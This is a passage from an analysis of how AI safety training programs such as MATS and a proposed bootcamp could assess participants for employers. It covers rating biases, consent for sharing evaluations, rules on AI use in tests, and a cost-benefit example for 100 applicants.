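MATS already collects something similar, and its data show how hard it is to get four separate judgments from one person. Its mentors rate fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* analyzed the ratings of 370 fellows in four cohorts and found that a single overall factor explained between 60 and 69 percent of the variation. If four ratings all correlate with each other at *r*, the share that one factor explains is

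(1 + 3*r*) / 4,

so the typical correlation between two of these ratings was somewhere between 0.47 and 0.59.

MATS attributes this overlap to the halo effect, in which a mentor's general impression of a person influences every rating. Some of the overlap may be real, since people who know a subject well often do better research on it. Either way, an employer learns much less from four high scores than it would if they were independent.

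The average score mentors give fellows is also weak evidence of whether a program is improving. MATS (2026) reports that this average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for four cohorts, even though the admissions process changed. The fellows may have been equally good each time, or mentors may compare each fellow with others they have recently met.

A better form would ask about events, with prompts such as "How often did this person need help to continue?" and "Describe a time they abandoned an idea, and why." These are harder to answer from a general impression than a request for a score out of 10. More than one person should fill in the form. Saal (1980) reviews early research on ratings of army personnel, which found that averaging several people's judgments made them more accurate.

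The form could also ask for predictions that someone can check later. In its winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked mentors what each of 56 fellows could achieve. They thought 77 percent could be the first author of a paper at a top conference, 41 percent could get an offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16 percent could found a new safety organization. If a mentor's predictions prove accurate over several years, employers have a reason to trust that mentor's later ones.

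Grading a person's written plan is a poor substitute for an evaluation by someone who worked with them. MATS has reviewers score fellows' research plans. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that these scores correlated with mentors' ratings at 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three consecutive cohorts. The scores had almost no correlation with whether fellows later published.

A bootcamp version of the form should let teaching assistants answer "I didn't see this", because a guess about a participant's independence based on four weeks of set exercises could badly mislead an employer.

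### Work in a shared codebase

The employers' last relevant request was for fellows to work in a large shared codebase, as engineers do at AI companies. Each fellow would have to understand other people's code, propose changes and revise them after review. Research projects that start without existing code don't teach these skills.

Code review suits both teaching and screening better than most methods. A reviewer's comments teach the participant, and employers can later read those comments along with the participant's replies. The exchange may also show whether the participant notices when AI has written badly designed code.

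Employers have trouble testing this kind of work themselves. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume writes that Claude now does much of the coding for Anthropic's performance engineers, which leaves them with difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to check that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. Bootcamp participants who have worked on the same code for several weeks have both.

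But participants might spend half of a four-week course learning their way around a large codebase, and experienced engineers would have to review every change. AI companies are also unlikely to open their own code to outsiders, so a bootcamp would probably use an open-source safety tool. The work may still not lead to the jobs it most resembles, because the largest companies fill most of their safety engineering roles with existing staff.

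### Keeping assessment away from teaching

Participants would have less reason to hide their confusion if the course had an ungraded teaching phase, followed by an assessed phase that starts on a date announced in advance. Nanda's three weeks of preparation and two weeks of research come close to this. Participants also have to believe that the teaching phase won't affect their assessment, so different people should do the assessing. A teaching assistant who helps in the first phase and votes on participants in the second will remember who asked the basic questions.

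Separating the phases doesn't remove the pressure on participants. Nanda says they are generally kind and cooperative, but some find it very stressful to know that most of them won't be chosen. A bootcamp could reduce this stress by letting people do an ungraded project during the assessment weeks instead of being assessed.

Staff should also get participants' consent before sharing anything about them, and should ask for it before the assessed phase. A refusal reveals less at that point because nobody knows yet how the participants will do. If they decide after seeing their results, the people with good results will agree and the rest will refuse, and employers will soon treat a refusal as a bad result. Participants who consent early should still see the evaluation before an employer does and be able to correct mistakes in it.

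The same rule has to cover private conversations. Recruiters have asked ARENA's organizers which participants stood out, and answering informally would make the consent form meaningless. Staff could instead send employers the written evaluations of every participant who consented. Employers would lose some candid remarks, but quiet participants would no longer depend on an organizer remembering them.

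People who don't get an offer have still given up weeks, so they should at least receive their evaluation and an explanation of it. Nanda does more than this. In one cohort, five people who didn't get past the short program found other mentors through it, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their projects into papers. The median participant rated the short program as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

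### Rules for AI use

A new AI model can make an assessed task obsolete within months. Hume designed a take-home test in which candidates made a program run faster on a simulated chip, and about 1,000 people took it. In 2025 Claude Opus 4 outperformed almost all of them within the four-hour limit. Hume made the test harder and cut it to two hours, and Claude Opus 4.5 then matched the best human score.

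Hume decided against banning AI because a ban would be hard to enforce and engineers use AI at work. Some colleagues suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude could alone, but people typically spend half of the two hours reading the problem and might have spent the rest trying to understand what Claude had done. Hume finally replaced the task with puzzles in a tiny, strange programming language. Opus 4.5 failed to solve them. The puzzles look much less like the job, which Hume accepted to keep the test informative. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the puzzles may need replacing too.

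Unclear rules about AI use are unfair to applicants. In 2026, an AI detector flagged at least one answer from 37 percent of the 2,104 MATS applicants whose writing it checked, according to MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*. Mentors shortlisted applicants about half as often when the detector flagged their explanation of their research interests. MATS couldn't tell whether reviewers were penalizing AI use or the answers were worse. Detectors also make mistakes, especially about non-native English speakers who use AI only to edit.

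Relying on scores alone can also be misleading. In a test of research taste, 24 applicants whom MATS judged to have misused AI averaged 64 points, the same as applicants in the top grade. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors shortlisted only three of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top grade.

A bootcamp that both teaches and assesses could use these rules:

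1. Say for each task whether participants may use AI. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* does this by stage, and tells candidates to do take-home tasks without Claude unless the instructions allow it.
2. In the teaching phase, let participants decide, but mark the few exercises that are worth writing by hand.
3. Before every run, give each assessed task to the best available model with only the written instructions. Replace the task if the model's answer would pass.
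4. In the assessed phase, allow AI for research projects and pay for the same tools for everyone, so that the results don't depend on who can afford them.
5. Afterwards, ask each participant to explain their choices in person and predict, without AI, what would happen if one part of the experiment changed.
6. Never reject anyone because of a detector's verdict alone.

Asking participants to explain their projects in person takes perhaps half an hour each. This is probably the most useful of these rules, because it still works when an AI model could have done the whole project.

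### An example with 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people apply to a program, safety organizations have eight jobs to fill, and the best 20 applicants would be suitable. The entry test costs $200 a person and has a validity of 0.33, the newer figure for work samples. The 32 highest scorers attend two weeks of teaching and two weeks of assessed research, which together cost $10,000 a person by the earlier estimate. Assessing them costs another $1,500 a person, or about two and a half days of an assessor's time at a salary of $150,000.

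If scores and performance follow bell curves, the entry test admits about 10 of the 20 suitable applicants and 22 of the 80 others. It rejects the other half of the suitable applicants before anyone sees them work.

Employers then hire the eight people who do best in the assessed phase. In the table, informative observation has a validity of 0.44 and a correlation of 0.5 with the entry test. Observation that adds little has a validity of 0.33 and a correlation of 0.7 with the test. The baseline for both columns is an employer who skips the program and hires the eight highest scorers on the test.

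| | Test alone | Informative observation | Observation that adds little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people among eight hires | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Share of hires who are unsuitable | 60% | 51% | 59% |
| Extra value of the hires over three years | – | $296,000 | $18,000 |
| Cost of the assessment | – | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Gain or loss from assessing | – | $248,000 | −$30,000 |

If donors already fund a course for its teaching, whether organizers should also assess participants depends on how informative observation is. If it is informative, the assessment is worth about six times its $48,000 cost. If it adds little, the organizers should spend that money on teaching instead. Running the whole program only to screen people loses money in both cases because it costs $368,000.

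Even informative observation isn't worthwhile if it harms the teaching too much. The $248,000 gain would disappear if being assessed reduced the value of what each of the 32 participants learned by $7,750.

Lowering the entry bar wouldn't help much. Admitting 50 people would let in about 14 of the suitable applicants, but the 18 extra places would cost $207,000, and the eight hires would be no better on average if employers still chose on observation alone. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* favors a first filter that keeps nearly everyone mentors will want, along with many people they won't. This makes sense at MATS, where somebody then reads each application. Organizers of a four-week course would do better to add a second cheap test before it starts.

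It isn't clear which column is more accurate. No bootcamp seems to have published suitable data, but MATS has compared applicants' coding-test scores with mentors' later ratings. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that the test predicted admission fairly well, but its correlations with the ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02 in three cohorts. Mentors were therefore noticing something the test didn't measure, which favors the informative column. But the ratings might not predict job performance any better than the test does.

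MATS concluded that it should drop the coding test or give it less weight. The data don't fully justify this, because the test had probably helped decide who got in. Applicants with low scores needed other strengths to be admitted, and those strengths could have hidden a real connection between coding and performance. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave shortlisted MATS applicants a five-hour engineering task, and MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS's overall entry score and the results of the 87 people who completed it. This comparison has the same problem, because all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection.

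A bootcamp could find out how much observation adds by keeping its entry and observation scores and asking employers a year or two later how its graduates were doing. Among the people admitted in this example, observation has a validity of 0.37 if it is informative and 0.21 if it adds little. Reliably distinguishing the two would require job performance data on about 265 graduates, which is more than eight runs of 32 people even if every graduate found a job.
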